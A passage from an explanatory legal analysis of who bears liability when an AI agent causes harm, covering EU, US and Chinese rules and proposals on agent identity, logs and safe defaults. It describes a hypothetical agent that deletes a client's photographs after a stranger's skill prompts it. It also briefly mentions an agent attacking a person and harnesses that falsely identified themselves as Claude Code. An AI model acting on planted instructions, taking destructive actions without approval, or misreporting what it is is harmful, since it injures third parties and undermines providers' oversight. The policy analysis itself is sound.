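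If a company instead sells Sam an agent built on Lena's framework, the company is the manufacturer of the whole product and is liable for defective components, including free ones. It can't pass the claim on to Lena under the directive, since she is exempt. It seems reasonable for the company to bear the cost, because it earns money from the product and can test it and buy insurance.

### The AI Act's exemption and its exceptions

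The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI systems and the models inside them, but gives Priya no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025, so fault-based claims like hers against Sam still depend on national law.

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption does not apply if someone places such a system on the market, or puts it into service, as a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. It also does not apply if the system falls under the Act's prohibited practices or transparency rules.

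The transparency rules are the exception most likely to affect a personal agent. Under Article 50, the provider of a system meant to deal directly with people must design it so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that emails Priya to rearrange a meeting could be such a system. Lena has a good argument that the rule doesn't apply to her, because placing a system on the market requires a commercial activity, but a company that sells a hosted version of her framework couldn't make that argument.

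In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. This would not affect the case, because an assistant that files invoices is not high-risk.

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on model providers since August 2, 2025. They must document their models, give information to developers who build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A company that publishes an open-weight model is exempt from most of the documentation, unless the model is among the most capable. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. The duties make Anthropic responsible for Claude in general, but not for each action of an agent that runs on Claude, such as deleting a folder.

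Sam may also have to notify a regulator. Accidentally destroying clients' personal data can count as a breach under the EU's data-protection law, and Sam would then have 72 hours to report it unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for software and connected devices. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must supply products with secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and a record of relevant activity that users can turn off. They must also fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

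An agent framework with no sandbox and no approval prompts would have trouble meeting the Act's requirement for secure defaults. But Lena isn't a manufacturer under the Act. The Commission published guidance on July 27, 2026, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that an individual who offers free open-source software is outside the Act. A donation link doesn't change this, even if donations exceed her costs. She could lose the exemption if she gave updates only to donors, since the donations would then work like a price. People who contribute code without controlling releases aren't responsible for the project either.

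Claude is also mostly outside the Act, because Sam uses it as a remote service rather than installing it. The Act therefore places few duties on anyone in this case. A company that built Lena's framework into a product would have more duties. It would have to check her code with due diligence, report any vulnerability it found to her, and share any fix it wrote. Work by these regulated companies might make Lena's framework more secure than she could make it alone.

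Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) confirms that the guidance changed none of these dates and that the EU's reporting platform opened on September 11. Volunteers like Lena may report voluntarily, but cyberresilienceact.eu notes that the platform did not accept voluntary reports when it opened.

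Technical standards may arrive late. The Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA* gives October 30, 2027 as the expected date for further standards, six weeks before the main rules apply.

### Is the OpenClaw Foundation a steward?

The Cyber Resilience Act sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards". A steward is an organisation that provides sustained support for free software and plays a main role in keeping it viable, but isn't its manufacturer. An individual cannot be a steward. The software must ultimately be intended for commercial use, for example inside other companies' products.

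In its July announcement, OpenClaw described the Foundation as a steward, but the legal category depends on what an organisation does. The Foundation is a legal entity with its own engineers. Companies such as Microsoft build on OpenClaw and contribute code to it, which the Act's recitals treat as a sign that software is intended for commercial use. The Foundation is also unlikely to be a manufacturer, because the recitals don't count a non-profit's development of free software as commercial if all its earnings after costs go to non-profit aims.

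Steinberger's final say over the project makes the answer less certain. Under the guidance, as Orrick describes it, whoever publishes open-source software and has primary control over its development and releases is responsible for it. That could be Steinberger, although as an individual he can't be a steward. But a steward is defined by giving a project sustained support and keeping it viable, and the Foundation does both. OpenAI also supports the project, so an authority might ask whether it is a steward too.

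A paid version could also affect who is responsible. Simplify's *OpenClaw Foundation*, a page on a jobs site, lists a September 30 headline from The Register about an OpenClaw "enterprise edition". If a company sells that edition to European customers as software they install, the company is probably its manufacturer, though the Foundation could still be the steward of the free version.

The Foundation therefore very probably fits the category, though the details are open to dispute. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an industry coalition thinks the guidance left some concerns unresolved, including steward status.

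A steward must adopt a written security policy and cooperate with authorities. A steward that only raises money has little to report, while one that helps develop the software must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. A steward that runs the project's development systems must also report severe incidents that affect them, such as an attacker taking over the account that publishes updates. The Foundation employs engineers, so it probably has to report at least exploited vulnerabilities. A steward wouldn't have to report an agent's mistaken deletion, like the one in Sam's case.

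Published advice conflicts on when these reporting duties begin. LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects* gives September 11, 2026, and says the Linux Foundation's legal entities will file reports for the projects they host. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA*, a law firm's annotated copy of the rule, gives December 11, 2027. The later date fits the text better. Article 14, which took effect in September 2026, places the reporting duty on manufacturers. Article 24 extends it to stewards, and the Act doesn't list Article 24 among the provisions that apply early. Following the earlier date is still sensible, since a steward loses little if it is ready 15 months early.

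Whichever date is right, the European Union cannot fine stewards under the Act. An authority can ask for documents and cooperation but has little direct leverage over an American charity. Its power over Steinberger personally may also be shrinking, since Fortune reported in February that he planned to move to the United States after being frustrated by European regulation. Companies that sell OpenClaw-based products in Europe are easier to reach and can be fined.

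### The United States

If Lena, Sam and Priya all lived in the United States, Priya's best claim would still be against Sam. Strict product liability generally applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, and American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. Courts also tend to reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so Sam would have difficulty recovering the duplicate payment from Lena or Anthropic.

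California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that someone else's mistake caused the loss, or that nobody could have foreseen it.

Federal work on agents has so far been voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comments on agent security in January 2026. In February, it launched an initiative on agent standards, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how an organisation could identify its agents and control what they may access. NIST's standards don't bind Lena, but a government contract can require them, and a court can treat them as evidence of what a careful company would do.

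Congress was considering three major proposals on frontier AI in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. They mainly target companies that develop frontier models. An agent framework contains no model, so a project like Lena's appears to fall outside these proposals.

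The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to addressing Priya's problem because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Priya could then have a claim against Anthropic for something Claude did inside Lena's harness. Deciding whose action it was would be hard, because Claude requested the deletion, but the stranger's skill prompted the request, and Lena's harness carried it out without asking Sam. A rule that always held the model's developer liable would be simple, but it would give labs a reason to refuse to serve open frameworks they can't inspect.

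### China

In March 2026 the Chinese government moved to restrict the use of OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks. It cited the agents' energy use and the risk that they would delete or leak data. Around the same time, Shenzhen, Wuxi and other cities were subsidising OpenClaw projects.

These policies are less contradictory than they look, because the restriction concerns what sensitive institutions run on their computers, while the subsidies are for developing an industry. A city can pay a startup to build an agent for online shops while a local bank forbids its staff to install it. Still, the subsidies encourage wider use of software that the national government considers risky.

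The Chinese restriction is also easier to enforce than a rule on developers. If Sam worked at a state bank, the bank could block both OpenClaw and Lena's framework on its own machines. If the bank's policy covered agents in general, running a renamed fork would violate it too. The restriction doesn't protect people who run agents at home.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer such services to the public, so a company hosting agents for Chinese customers has duties that a hobbyist publishing code does not. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, so a Chinese equivalent of Lena's framework could stay online. Neither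 set of rules settles who pays for the damage when an agent deletes a user's folder.

### Identity, logs and safe defaults

Lena could have prevented the loss by changing one default, but none of these laws requires her to. Governments could try to fix this with new rules for frameworks, but if a rule required Lena to add a safeguard, anyone could publish a copy of her framework without it. Each proposal therefore depends on who could enforce it outside the code.

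| Proposal | Who could enforce it | What someone with a fork could do |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent identity** | Banks, websites and other services that agents connect to | Leave out the identity and lose access, or pose as a person |
| **Activity logs** | Labs and connected services, for their own records; regulators, for commercial products | Turn off or alter the log on their own machine |
| **Safe defaults** | Regulators, for commercial products; maintainers, for the official version | Restore the old defaults |

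An agent identity is a credential that shows which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. OpenClaw reports that the Foundation has convened a council on agent identity. A bank could refuse payments from agents without this credential, and users couldn't get around the refusal by changing the framework's code. But an agent that uses Sam's own login in a web browser looks much like Sam, so the bank would also need a way to detect it. Agent identities would be most useful when an agent harms a stranger. Scott Shambaugh, for example, might have learned at once who operated the agent that attacked him. Agent identities would also make anonymous use harder, including for people with good reasons to be anonymous.

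Knowing whose agent it was wouldn't have saved Priya's photographs, since everyone already knew. A log could help decide who pays by showing whether the skill's instructions called for the deletion, whether Claude misread them, and what the harness allowed, though it wouldn't have saved the photographs either. Someone who misuses an agent will turn off the log, but most people who have accidents will have left it on. Labs and banks keep separate records that a fork can't erase, but these cover only the agent's dealings with that lab or bank. Longer and more detailed logs would also expose more of the user's private life if someone stole them.

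Of the three, only safe defaults would probably have prevented the loss, because either an approval prompt or a sandbox could have stopped the deletion. A lab can't reliably require such settings as a condition of using its models, since an open harness can misreport what it is doing, as some did when they identified themselves to Anthropic as Claude Code.

Secure defaults remain useful even if someone publishes a fork without them, because they mainly protect people who never change their settings, and those people are unlikely to look for such a fork. The European Union will require secure defaults from manufacturers starting in December 2027, which gives companies that build on OpenClaw a reason to ask for them in the official version. Extending the requirement to volunteers would add little, because a regulator would struggle to find them all and some would stop publishing. Starting with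 the few projects that most people install, and the organisations that run them, would be more practical.
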